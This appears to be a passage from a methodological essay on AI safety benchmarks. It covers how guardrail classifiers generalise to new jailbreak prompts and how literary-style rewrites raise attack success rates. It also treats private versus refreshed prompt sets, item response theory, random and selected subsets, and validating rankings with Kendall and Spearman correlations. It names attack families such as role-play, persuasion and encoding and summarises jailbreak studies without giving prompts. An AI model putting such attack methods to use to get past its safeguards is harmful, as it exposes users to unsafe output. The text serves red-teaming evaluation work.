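| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 24 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5 |

The mix explains nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop but very little of Qwen3Guard-8B's.

The most serious rival explanation for Qwen3Guard-8B's result is that the new prompts were harder. Many public prompts ask openly for something harmful, while Young wrote new ones with plausible professional settings. In one, a supposed supplier asks how to get access to a company's vendor database. A real supplier might ask the same thing, so allowing it may reflect a different standard from the annotators' rather than a failure to detect harm. Young reports that the annotators agreed closely, which shows that they applied the same standard but not that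 every guardrail should use it.

Young's comparison is mostly between old, open requests and new, disguised ones. Adding new open requests and old disguised ones would create a crossed design that could separate novelty from difficulty. If Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the new open requests, familiarity with the public prompts from training would be an unlikely explanation for the drop. If it caught only 50%, that explanation would be much more plausible.

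For a buyer, a guardrail's accuracy on the new prompts is a better guide than the size of its drop in accuracy, the measure of generalisation that Young recommends as the main standard. A guardrail that guessed at random would show no drop, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has the smallest drop in the study largely because it is mediocre on both sets. Ideally, missed attacks and false alarms would be reported separately.

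### How far this carries over to models' own responses

Chat models have more varied training than detectors, so they may cope better with unfamiliar templates. The few studies that train a model itself to refuse, and test it on material held out of training, report results that are mixed but generally better than those for detectors.

Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on safety examples in 44 languages and tested them in 60. After training, the attack success rate in the 16 languages absent from the training data was at most 1.2 points higher than in the others. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts some of a model's internal components. The version trained only on plain harmful requests rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, and the version trained on three attack families rejected 96.6%. This is a counter-example to the idea that a defence must be trained on many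 kinds of attack.

Other results are weaker. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) reports that safety training reduced the success of unseen jailbreak methods by 10% to 30%. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) trained reasoning models to refuse plain harmful requests. This helped considerably against three types of attack that weren't in the training, but less against the more varied prompts in WildJailbreak. A larger training set gave a similar success rate on WildJailbreak, and the paper suggests that training needs to include attacks as well as plain requests.

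The detector studies are therefore useful for deciding how to build a test, since the same template can appear on both sides of a data split whatever is being tested. They don't reliably show how large the drop will be for a chat model. They do apply directly when a benchmark's judge is a trained classifier, because such a judge can also learn the quirks of its training data.

### A shift of style

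The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond when harmful requests are written in a different style. It takes requests from AILuminate, a public MLCommons benchmark, and uses a language model to rewrite them in five literary or scholarly styles. Across 31 models, the attack success rate was 3.84% on the original requests and 55.14% on the rewritten ones. The rate for individual styles ranged from 36.83% to 64.68%.

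Developers' models also differed much more on the rewrites than on the original requests. The rate on rewritten requests was 16.73% for Anthropic's models and above 65% for those of several other companies. When nearly every model refuses nearly every plain request, changing the style can reveal differences between them.

The size of the change is harder to interpret because each style has its own fixed template, which also gives the model an analytical task. The results can't separate the effects of style, template and task, and with only five templates, they may not apply to other unusual styles. A fairer test of style alone would put the original requests into the same templates and present the rewritten ones without them.

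As in Golchin and Wetter's test, the rewriting itself may have worked as a new attack. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the rewrites and was also one of the three judges, though a response needed two votes to count as unsafe.

Galisai and colleagues report an overall success rate of 55.75%, which is higher than the 55.14% they report for rewritten requests alone. Including the original requests should make the overall rate lower, so the figures are inconsistent, but the difference is too small to affect the main result.

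### Private and refreshed prompt sets

Any shift wears off once developers can train on the prompts. A builder can keep the prompts private or replace them regularly, but each option has a price:

| Prompt set | Secrecy | Reproducibility | Comparability over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and fixed | None | Anyone can repeat the test | Same prompts, but later models may have trained on them |
| Private and fixed | Good until the prompts leak | Only the owner can repeat the test | Good while the prompts stay secret |
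| Refreshed | Good for each new round | Good for old rounds, if the owner publishes them | Poor unless the rounds overlap |

PIDS-Bench is public and fixed. Shire and Kim publish a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if the file changes, so other researchers can confirm that they are using the same prompts. Young sensibly withheld his attack templates to prevent misuse, but this means outsiders can't check whether his new prompts were harder than the public ones or whether the labels were right.

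The owner of a private test set can still publish its checksum to prove later that the prompts didn't change between two tests. Independent reviewers can inspect the prompts under an agreement not to share them. Secrecy is harder to guarantee when the model runs on its developer's computers, because every test sends the prompts there.

A builder who refreshes a benchmark should rerun several older models in each round, or carry over a secret set of prompts from one round to the next, so that scores can be compared across rounds. LiveBench, a general benchmark that Young cites, updates its questions every month. Suppose a safety benchmark did the same, and model A had an attack success rate of 20% in January and model B had one of 15% in June. The June prompts might have been easier, so these scores don't show that model B is safer. If model A's rate on the June prompts is 12%, model A is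 safer than model B on those prompts.

A builder can also measure how much publication has affected the scores. In the invented benchmark, the builder could randomly choose half the templates in each attack family, 72 of the 144 in total, publish their prompts and keep the others private. The two halves should be about equally difficult, so if later models do much better on the public half, they have probably benefited from seeing its templates. As a check, models released before publication should do about equally well on both halves.

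Young's comparison lacked this safeguard because his public and new prompts had different authors and styles. The random division still has limited precision. If r = 0.2, each half gives about as much information as 200 independent prompts, and the difference between two rates near 20% has a margin of error of about 8 points. Detecting a smaller advantage would take more templates.

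## Choosing a small subset

Running the full invented benchmark on one model produces 720 responses, and a judge has to label them all. A developer who wants to test every new version of a model, or to run each prompt ten times, may prefer a subset of 72 prompts. The simplest method is to choose the prompts at random. Random subsets do surprisingly well, so a more elaborate method has to beat them by enough to justify the extra effort.

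### Random sampling within cells

Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 20% of the 720 prompts. If each unsafe response scores 1 and each safe one 0, the scores have a standard deviation σ of 0.4. When the builder draws k of the N prompts at random, the standard error of the subset's rate, as an estimate of the full set's rate, is:

SE = σ × √[(N − k) / (k(N − 1))]

With N = 720 and k = 72, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of 8.8 points. The standard error falls to 2.6 points with 180 prompts and 1.5 points with 360, and reaches zero when the subset is the full set.

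Stratified random sampling draws separately from each cell, here one prompt from each of the 72, so differences between cells no longer add to the error. If the model never fails in half the cells and fails on four of the ten prompts in each of the others, the error drops from 4.5 to 4.1 points. If the cells make no more difference than a random grouping would, the error stays at 4.5. The gain is modest because most of the variation is usually between prompts in the same cell.

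Coverage is a better reason to stratify. A simple random draw of 72 prompts would leave about 25 of the 72 cells empty, and could by chance include few encoded prompts or few long ones. The builder should also take at most one prompt from each template, so the subset draws on 72 of the 144 templates.

The formula measures only how far the subset's rate may be from the full set's. For new prompts, the full set's margin was 3.9 points with 144 templates and r = 0.2. The subset's 72 prompts come from different templates, so they count as independent, and their margin is 9.2 points. Each attack family has only 12 prompts in the subset, so the margin on a family's rate is about 22 points even as an estimate of the full set's figure, which is too wide for the subset to replace the separate results for each family.

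Rankings are less affected, because every model answers the same prompts. In the earlier paired comparison, model A alone failed on 48 prompts and model B alone on 12. A random subset of 72 prompts would contain about six of those 60. It would rank the models correctly about 92% of the time, tie them 5% and reverse them 3%.

### Item response theory

A random subset includes many prompts that nearly every model handles in the same way. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates which prompts tell models apart. It treats models as exam candidates and prompts as exam questions, or items. In the version that recent safety studies use, the probability of a safe response is:

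P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's level of safety and b is the item's difficulty, the value of θ at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply that chance rises as θ increases near b.

An item's information is the amount it contributes to an estimate of θ:

Information = a²P(1 − P)

| Discrimination (a) | Difficulty | Chance of a safe response | Information |
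|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | At the model's level | 50% | 1.0 |
| 2 | One unit harder | 12% | 0.42 |
| 2 | Three units harder | 0.2% | 0.01 |
| 1 | At the model's level | 50% | 0.25 |

The item three units harder gives almost no information about this model, because the model is nearly certain to fail it. A hundred such items would give about as much information as one at the model's own level. For a much safer model, the same item could be the most informative of the four. The standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so 25 items with information of 1.0 each would give an error of 0.2.

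Estimating a and b requires responses to the full benchmark from many models. School exams have thousands of candidates, but few benchmarks have results for more than a couple of hundred models. With so few models, some prompts will separate them perfectly by luck, and the estimated discrimination of those prompts then grows without limit.

If you choose the items with the highest estimated discrimination in a small group of models, without correcting the estimates, many of them will have ranked high by chance. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* by dividing their models into two halves and estimating the item values separately in each. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other half on AdvBench, and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates towards typical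 values, raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test gives every model the same items, chosen to be informative across the whole range of models. An adaptive test chooses them one at a time:

1. Start by assuming that the model has an average level of safety.
2. Give it the unused item with the most information at that level.
3. Re-estimate θ from all the responses so far.
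4. Repeat until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out.

A safe response raises the estimate of θ, so the next item is usually harder. An adaptive test therefore wastes few prompts, but two models may answer almost entirely different prompts. Their failure rates aren't comparable, since the safer model will have had harder prompts, and Miller's paired method doesn't apply. Only the estimates of θ can be compared, and they depend on accurate values of a and b.

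In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) recommend fixed subsets when comparability and simplicity matter most, and adaptive tests when accuracy per prompt does. They also point out that calibration requires collecting responses up front, which is worthwhile only if many later models take the shorter test. For the invented benchmark, calibrating with 100 models would take 72,000 responses. A test of 72 prompts saves 648 responses per model, so the builder would need to test about 111 more models to save as many responses as calibration used, unless those responses already existed.

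### How the safety studies compare with random selection

Spagliardi and colleagues tested both approaches on six safety benchmarks, each with results from 29 to 82 models. They held out 10 models at random and used the others to fit the item values and choose a fixed subset. They then compared the held-out models' ranking on the subset with their ranking on the full benchmark. They repeated this for 70 to 100 random splits and averaged the rank correlations.

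The table gives results for the smallest subset size they tried at which the adaptive test reached 0.90. The test never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, where they stopped at just over 3,000 items. At each step, the fixed method adds the item that most reduces the total error in the models' estimated levels.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Items in subset | Adaptive | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
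| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On AIR-Bench, six adaptively selected items did far better than six random ones, but random selection caught up at about 50 items. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that the benchmark has few highly discriminating items. The selection methods use them up quickly, and a larger random draw picks up some of them by chance.

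Random selection was at least as good on HarmBench, and on SafetyBench it reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items. Deliberate selection did help on very short SafetyBench tests, where 19 items gave a correlation of about 0.71, against 0.46 for random selection. It probably did poorly on longer tests partly because each split left only 19 models for estimating the discrimination and difficulty of more than 11,000 items.

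Spagliardi and colleagues also tested whether they could predict when selection will help from how much a benchmark's items vary in discrimination, since a selection method can't pick better items if all of them are equally good. The variation was only partly predictive. Selection clearly helped on SimpleSafetyTests, which had the least variation, but not on HarmBench, which had more.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a larger group of models and a stronger random baseline. They collected responses from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. In each of 20 random splits, they used 75% of the models to fit the item values and choose the subsets, then tested the subsets on the other 25%. They compared each chosen subset with 100 random subsets that had the same number of items from each benchmark, and used the same regression to estimate the full score from the chosen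 and random subsets.

The eight benchmarks didn't measure a single quality called safety. Models' results fell into three groups, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They built a fixed test of 25 items for each:

| Test | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
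| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Item selection made a large difference to the truthfulness ranking but very little to contextual harm. Ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 25 items, the error was 4% to 21% lower. With 50 items, random selection matched or beat the adaptive test at estimating full scores on five of the eight benchmarks.

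The adaptive test kept its advantage for longer on a combined score from all eight benchmarks, where random selection needed about 55 items to match the error of 25 adaptive ones. The fixed test had lower error than random selection only up to 50 items, and higher error after that.

The two studies' results differ on HarmBench, where only Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a clear benefit from item response theory. They used different models and judges, and their main measure was the error in the score rather than the ranking. In both studies, the benefit was greatest for very short tests. For a subset as large as 72 prompts, item response theory will probably add little to stratified random sampling.

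How the score is defined can matter more than how the items are selected. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, so strict models tend to do badly on it and well on HarmBench. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed its scoring direction before averaging the eight benchmarks, the rank correlation from 25 random items rose from 0.65 to 0.82. None of the selection methods they tested improved on random sampling by as much. The reversal also changes what the average measures, because every benchmark in it then rewards strictness. The harmless twins in the invented benchmark should therefore have their own subset and a score separate from the attack success rate.

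### BestRand: the best of 128 random subsets

A typical random subset is good, but an occasional one is badly wrong. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, propose a cheap way of avoiding the bad ones, called BestRand. With its default settings and a subset of 72 prompts, it works like this:

1. Draw a random pool four times the size of the subset, here 288 prompts, and run five "probe" models on it.
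2. Calculate each probe model's average score over the whole pool.
3. Draw 128 candidate subsets of 72 prompts at random from the pool. For each one, compare the five probe models' scores on the subset with their scores on the pool, and add up the squared differences.
4. Keep the candidate with the smallest total, and run all the other models on it.

The third step reuses responses from the first, so the search takes almost no extra compute. The probe models produce 1,440 responses in total, as many as two runs of the full benchmark.

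Bad draws happen because a random subset may contain too many easy or too many hard prompts. If models had nothing in common, a subset that was easy for one model might be hard for another, and the errors would largely cancel in the average. But models often share training data and similar designs, so they tend to fail on the same prompts. Let ρ be the average correlation between models' results across prompts. If the models are equally variable, the average error of M models on the same random subset has a standard deviation of:

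s = SE × √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

Ling and colleagues call this average error the common shift. Testing more models shrinks only the second term. With the earlier standard error of 4.5 points and ρ = 0.4, s is 3.0 points for 10 models and 2.9 for 100, and it never falls below 2.8. With ρ = 0, it would be 1.4 points for 10 models and 0.4 for 100. With ρ = 0.4 and 100 models, at least 3.5% of random subsets would give an average error of more than 6 points. A builder who drew one of these subsets could test a hundred more models without discovering the problem.

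BestRand works because of the same correlation. A subset that is too easy for all five probe models is probably too easy for other models as well. Matching the probe models' scores removes only the part of the common shift that those scores can predict.

Ling and colleagues compared BestRand with random selection and several other methods on 70 benchmarks. These are the average errors, in percentage points, when each subset had 10% of the items:

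| Benchmarks | Random | BestRand |
|---|---|---|
| 44 text | 3.17 | 2.67 |
| 16 multimodal | 2.94 | 2.61 |
| 10 agent | 5.48 | 4.82 |

These are reductions of 11% to 16%. The chance of a high error fell by more, about half, compared with the three strongest alternatives, including random selection. When the researchers chose subsets using older models and tested the subsets on newer ones, BestRand had an average error of 1.73 points, compared with 2.01 for random selection. The methods that learn from past results all did worse than random selection in that test.

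The main comparison gives every method results from only five models, which favours BestRand. With hundreds or thousands of models, the best learning methods were about equally accurate. The benchmarks the paper names, such as GSM8K (maths) and HumanEval (programming), mostly test ability, so the improvement on safety benchmarks may be different. A probe model that refuses everything would be useless because it would have the same score on every candidate subset.

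BestRand should help more with estimating rates than with ranking models, because a subset that is too easy by the same amount for every model doesn't change their order. Ling and colleagues judge the methods mainly by the errors in their scores, partly because all the leading methods already ranked models well.

The published procedure does not use cells, but the builder can easily add them. The pool would contain four prompts from each cell. Each candidate subset would contain one prompt from each cell and at most one from each template.

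### Choosing prompts by difficulty

Some builders instead select prompts to make a benchmark harder or better at distinguishing between models. This creates a new benchmark, whose failure rate no longer estimates the failure rate on the original pool.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, started with 200 seed requests from HarmBench and used existing attacks to produce a large pool of prompts. They tried each prompt on four small open models, then compared four ways of choosing the final benchmark. One was random. Another took the prompts that succeeded against the most models. A third went through the seed requests in turn and took the most successful prompt for each, and a fourth combined the second and third. The results come from 10 other models:

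| Selection rule | Average attack success rate | Pairs of models clearly separated | Seed requests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| Most successful overall | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Most successful for each seed request | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |
| Combined | 80.3% | 75.6% | 100% |

The random set separated the most pairs of models, counting a pair as separated if the two models' 95% intervals don't overlap. Choosing the most successful prompts raised the average success rate by 29 points but dropped 45 of the 200 seed requests and separated seven fewer of the 45 pairs. A prompt that succeeds against nearly every model does little to distinguish them. Selecting within each seed request kept all 200 requests and separated only one fewer pair than the random set, though it raised the success rate by less.

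*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) uses a broader rule. Its system generates new prompts about safety, over-refusal, false answers and privacy. If a fraction p of models handles a prompt acceptably, the prompt's difficulty is 1 − p and its separability is p(1 − p). Separability is highest when half the models fail, and it has the same form as information in item response theory, apart from the discrimination term. The system also favours prompts that differ from existing benchmarks and from each other. It adds prompts one at a time by their weighted score and skips any too close in meaning to one already chosen.

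The models used to select prompts are separate from those used in the final test. Three small models guide the generation of prompts, a second group provides the scores for selecting them, and a third group is ranked on the selected prompts. On the selected safety prompts, the scores of 94% of pairs of models in the third group differed by more than one percentage point, compared with 85% for random subsets of the same size and 93% when prompts were chosen by difficulty alone.

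Choosing harder prompts improved separability for Deniz and colleagues but reduced it in *Jailbreak Distillation*, probably because the two pools had different initial failure rates. The 14 models for which Deniz and colleagues give individual safety results still handled an average of 82% of the selected prompts safely, so harder prompts brought the failure rate closer to 50%, where separability peaks. In the *Jailbreak Distillation* pool, attacks already succeeded 53% of the time, and harder prompts pushed the rate further above 50%. Benchmark builders should check the average failure rate before favouring harder prompts.

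### Choosing prompts by their effect on the ranking

aiXamine, the evaluation platform that hosts the safety part of SSP-Bench, lists a further step. It estimates how much each candidate prompt would shift the leaderboard, and prefers prompts that contribute to "a more discriminative ranking".

Choosing prompts that separate the models on a leaderboard makes the benchmark depend on which models happened to be there. It can also exaggerate chance differences between models. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on a random 20% of a benchmark's 720 prompts. They disagree on about 230 prompts, half in each direction. On a random subset of 72 prompts, the gap between their failure rates has a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points. If the builder instead picks 72 prompts at random from those on which the models disagree, the standard deviation rises to 9.8 points. The second subset therefore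 appears to separate the models better, even though they are equally safe.

Testing on other models, as Deniz and colleagues did, is the main protection against this. They also generated the safety prompts again with a much stronger group of guiding models, and the two final rankings were almost the same, with a Kendall correlation (another measure of agreement between orderings) of 0.93. This is good evidence that the choice of guiding models had little influence, but it doesn't test the leaderboard step, because the guiding models only affect what the system generates.

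Prompts can also be selected without using scores. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *EffiEval*, argue that choosing items on which models differ most can bias an evaluation. They run one model on the benchmark and choose the items that together activate as many different parts of its network as possible. They ranked 17 models using 100 items from each of four ability benchmarks, and compared these rankings with those from the full benchmarks. On GSM8K, the rank correlation was 0.992, compared with 0.953 for random selection, but the average error in the scores was larger (4.1 points against 2.9). On the other three benchmarks, the correlation was only 0.005 to 0.012 higher than with random selection.

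The method may transfer poorly to safety benchmarks. On one of the four benchmarks, the researchers had to replace their usual Llama model because its safety restrictions badly affected the results. If a model refuses most prompts in a safety benchmark, its internal activity may reflect the refusals more than the differences between the attacks.

*EffiEval* also objects to stratified sampling, because sampling each category in proportion to its size can miss rare categories. This criticism is fair for benchmarks with very uneven categories, but it doesn't apply to the invented benchmark, where every cell has ten prompts and contributes one to the subset.

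### Quotas that keep every cell filled

Selecting the most informative prompts can undo the balance of a crossed design. Suppose that current models rarely fail on the invented benchmark's encoded prompts but often fail on role-play and persuasion. The 72 most informative prompts might come from these families:

| Attack family | Current models' average unsafe rate | Most informative 72 | One per cell |
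|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 45% | 41 | 12 |
| Persuasion | 35% | 24 | 12 |
| Encoding | 2% | 0 | 12 |
| The other three together | 10% | 7 | 36 |

The last two rows of the table cover 48 of the 72 cells but contain only seven prompts, so at least 41 cells are empty. The subset may still rank the current models accurately, because those models hardly differ on the missing prompts.

The informative subset can rank models wrongly when a new model has a different weakness. Suppose model C fails on 60% of encoded prompts and 10% of all others, while model D fails on 15% of every family. On the full benchmark, C fails on 18% and D on 15%, so D is safer. On the informative subset, C fails on about 10% and D on 15%, so C appears safer. The subset with one prompt per cell has the same mix of families as the full set, so on average it gives the correct 18% and 15%.

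Both item response theory studies removed items on which all their models agreed, because these items do not help distinguish those models. This is reasonable for comparing models like the ones already tested, but a prompt that every current model refuses can reveal a fault in a later one. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination are relative to the models used to estimate them. Their shortest test can also miss such faults, because its six items sample at most six of the 314 risk categories in AIR-Bench.

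A quota sets the number of prompts that must come from each group. The builder can take the most informative prompt from each group, checking that no template appears twice. Designers of school exams use a more general method, called automated test assembly, in which software finds the most informative set of questions that satisfies a list of content rules. Deniz and colleagues base their selection on this method, though their main formula rewards variety instead of guaranteeing a set number of prompts for each topic.

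Quotas usually reduce the information a subset gives about current models. If the 72 prompts chosen without quotas have an average information of 0.9 and those chosen with quotas have 0.4, the standard error of θ rises from 0.12 to 0.19. But quotas don't always make a ranking less accurate. Spagliardi and colleagues tested a version of their fixed method that takes items in turn from four bands of difficulty. At the subset sizes in the earlier table, the bands lowered the rank correlation from 0.88 to 0.84 on AIR-Bench and from 0.90 to 0.84 on SimpleSafetyTests. On SafetyBench, they raised it from 0.82 to 0.91, and from 0.68 to 0.84 when the subset had only 68 items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar benefit from reserving items for a topic. The ranking from their 25-item truthfulness test had a correlation of 0.73 with the TruthfulQA ranking, compared with 0.60 when they spread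 25 items over all eight benchmarks.

Difficulty bands don't guarantee coverage of attack families, so the invented benchmark needs quotas based on its own factors. An adaptive test can apply the same rule by drawing each new prompt from a family that is below its quota.

The most informative prompts in a cell tend to be those that about half the models fail, so a subset made of them will usually overstate a low failure rate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues corrected for this with a regression that predicts a model's score on the full benchmark from its score on the subset. The correction depends on new models resembling the ones used to fit it. Drawing prompts at random within each cell needs no correction, so it is safer when the failure rate itself matters.

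A subset with fewer than 72 prompts can't fill every cell, but can keep each factor balanced. With 24 prompts, the builder can include each of the 24 combinations of attack family and pressure condition once and put eight prompts in each length band. Each family then has four prompts, and each pressure condition has six. This is a fractional design with a third of the cells, so it can't separate some interactions. At this size, choosing informative prompts within the quotas is more likely to be worth the effort of calibration, because both safety studies found the largest gains in tests of about 25 items or fewer.

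## Checking that the subset preserves rankings

A builder can check a subset by ranking the same models on it and on the full set, then comparing the two orders. Papers usually summarise the comparison as a single correlation, which can be close to 1 even when the subset gives the wrong order for the few models a buyer is deciding between.

### Spearman's and Kendall's correlations

Spearman's rank correlation depends on how far each model moves. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are n models:

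Spearman = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's rank correlation counts pairs of models. A pair agrees if both rankings put the same model ahead:

Kendall = (agreeing pairs − reversed pairs) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Both equal 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when they are opposite. Kendall's value is easier to interpret because the share of reversed pairs is (1 − Kendall) / 2, as *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) notes. A value of 0.90 therefore means 5% of pairs are in the wrong order. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which compares small training experiments with large ones, reports the share of correctly ordered pairs instead of the correlation, since it carries the same information. Spearman's value has no such simple meaning, but it is more sensitive to a large change in one model's rank because it squares d.

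Suppose that eight models have these attack success rates on the invented benchmark and on a 72-prompt subset:

| Model | Full set | Subset | Rank on full set | Rank on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 11% | 1 | 3 |
| B | 9% | 8% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 10% | 10% | 3 | 2 |
| D | 11% | 13% | 4 | 4 |
| E | 20% | 19% | 5 | 5 |
| F | 30% | 32% | 6 | 6 |
| G | 45% | 44% | 7 | 7 |
| H | 60% | 61% | 8 | 8 |

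Eight models make 28 pairs. The subset reverses two of them, A with B and A with C, so Kendall's tau is (26 − 2) / 28 = 0.86. Spearman's rho is 0.93, and the average error in the rates is about 1 point. Many readers would accept the subset based on those figures.

But both reversed pairs are among the four safest models, all within 3 points of one another. These four models form only six pairs, and Kendall's tau among them is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. A random ordering of four models would score at least that high 38% of the time. A company using the subset to find the safest model would pick B instead of A, which drops from first to third.

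The high overall value comes from the other 22 pairs, most of which almost any subset would rank correctly. If the builder added four more models that were clearly less safe than the rest, Kendall would rise to 0.94, although the subset would be no better. A wide spread of models can therefore hide ranking errors among the models being decided between.

*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the effects of changes to a company. It ranked 12 models on the benchmark and on real changes, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92. One model still fell from second on the benchmark to fifth on the real changes, because the models ranked fourth to eighth there had nearly equal scores.

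The order of close pairs is also the last to become stable as a benchmark grows. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of methods for tables that contain text, derives how often two independent benchmarks of the same size will disagree. For large benchmarks, the disagreement depends only on the pair of models hardest to tell apart.

When two models' 60 disagreements split 48 to 12, as in the earlier example, a random 72-prompt subset nearly always ranks the models correctly. When the split is 33 to 27, the subset ranks them correctly only about half the time, ties them 17% of the time and reverses them 32% of the time.

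### Ties

A subset of 72 prompts can produce only 73 different failure rates, so ties are common among models that rarely fail. For Spearman's correlation, tied models each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy. The shortcut formula based on rank differences is not exact when there are ties, so the builder should calculate the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks.

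Kendall's correlation has two common versions. Tau-a divides by the total number of pairs, N, so a tied pair adds nothing to the top of the fraction but still counts at the bottom. Tau-b reduces the denominator to allow for the number of pairs that tie in each ranking, T₁ and T₂:

tau-b = (agreeing pairs − reversed pairs) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

If the subset gave models A, B and C the same rate and ordered every other pair correctly, 25 pairs would agree and three would be tied, giving a tau-a of 0.89 and a tau-b of 0.94. Both are higher than the earlier 0.86, even though the subset would not show which of the three models is safest. A validation report should state whether it uses tau-a or tau-b and how many pairs are tied. With ties, (1 − Kendall) / 2 no longer gives the share of reversed pairs.

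### The validation protocol

The builder should choose the subset using one group of models and test it on another, so that chance patterns in the first group don't inflate the result.

The builder should hold out all of a developer's models at once and repeat this for each developer. Two versions of one developer's model may fail on the same prompts, so a random split that puts one version on each side makes the test too easy. The builder should also run a separate test, using older models to choose the subset and later releases to test it.

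*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) ran both kinds of test on methods that choose a few benchmarks from a larger collection and predict models' results on the others. On the HELM Lite collection, one method's R² (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) was 0.31 lower for newer models than for randomly held-out ones, after a correction for the general shift between older and newer models. Every other method had a similar drop. Without the correction, the first method seemed as accurate for newer models as for randomly held-out ones, because newer models can differ from older ones as a group and predicting that shift raised the method's score.

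The second comparison is between the chosen subset and at least several hundred random subsets drawn under the same quotas. Without those quotas, the builder couldn't tell whether the chosen subset did better because of its particular prompts or because the quotas balanced it. The report should state where the chosen subset falls in the whole range of random results, not just how it compares with their average.

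Random subsets also show how much agreement is possible at a given sample size. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool for finding test items that match a particular use, finds this ceiling by drawing random samples from a trusted set of items and comparing their rankings with the ranking on the whole set. A Kendall correlation of 0.84 between a 72-prompt subset and the full set is respectable if random subsets of that size reach only 0.85, but poor if they reach 0.95.

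Every correlation needs an interval that reflects uncertainty from the choice of both prompts and models. For prompts, the builder can use the cluster bootstrap and recalculate both rankings in each round. *RehearsalBench* keeps the benchmark ranking fixed when it computes its interval, so the interval omits the uncertainty in the benchmark's scores. A few items can also account for much of the agreement. When *RehearsalBench* left out two changes at American banks, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.73.

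To check how much the correlation depends on the choice of models, the builder can recalculate it many times, each time on a random 80% of the held-out models. Sampling without replacement is better because a model drawn twice would tie with itself. A single reversed pair lowers Kendall's tau by 0.13 with six held-out models, but by only 0.01 with 20.

Finally, the report needs more than the overall correlation. It should include:

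- the average and largest errors in the attack success rates
- the share of close pairs in the right order, with "close" defined in advance, for example as within 5 points on the full set
- separate rankings for each attack family, pressure condition and length band

The separate rankings will be noisy because each depends on only 12 to 24 prompts, so comparing them with random subsets is fairer than applying a fixed limit. The separate rankings are still worth calculating because a model's weakness to encoded prompts may barely change its overall rank.

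### A 40-task subset for AI teammates

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 240 tasks that test how models behave in a team. The tasks cover eight dimensions, including resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct. The paper tests 18 models, six of them also at a high reasoning setting, so its results have 24 rows.

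A smaller version of the test uses 40 tasks, five from each dimension, and needs 17% of the full test's runs. Within each dimension, the method adds tasks one at a time, always choosing the one that best reproduces the dimension's full score.

| Comparison with the full benchmark | Kendall | Average score error |
|---|---|---|
| Published 40 tasks, all 24 rows | 0.95 | 2.3 points |
| Tasks chosen on half the rows, tested on the other half | 0.90 | 3.4 points |
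| Random subsets of the same size | 0.88 | 3.7 points |

All 24 rows were used to choose the tasks, so the 0.95 is not a held-out result. The held-out figure is 0.90, averaged over 40 splits. Tasks were chosen separately for each split, so this figure evaluates the selection method rather than the published list.

The 12 held-out rows make 66 pairs, so a correlation of 0.90 means about 3.3 reversed pairs and 0.88 means about 4. Choosing the tasks therefore prevented less than one reversal. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice adds little to the ranking and that any balanced subset of this size keeps most of the order.

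Two details make the comparison less certain. First, the paper's text presents the random figures alongside the held-out ones, but according to a figure caption, the random subsets were compared over all 24 rows. This probably matters little for Kendall, which should be about the same, on average, for random halves of the rows as for all of them. Second, if the splits separated rows and not models, a model's results at its default setting could have been used to choose tasks that were then tested on the same model at the high setting. This could favour the chosen tasks.

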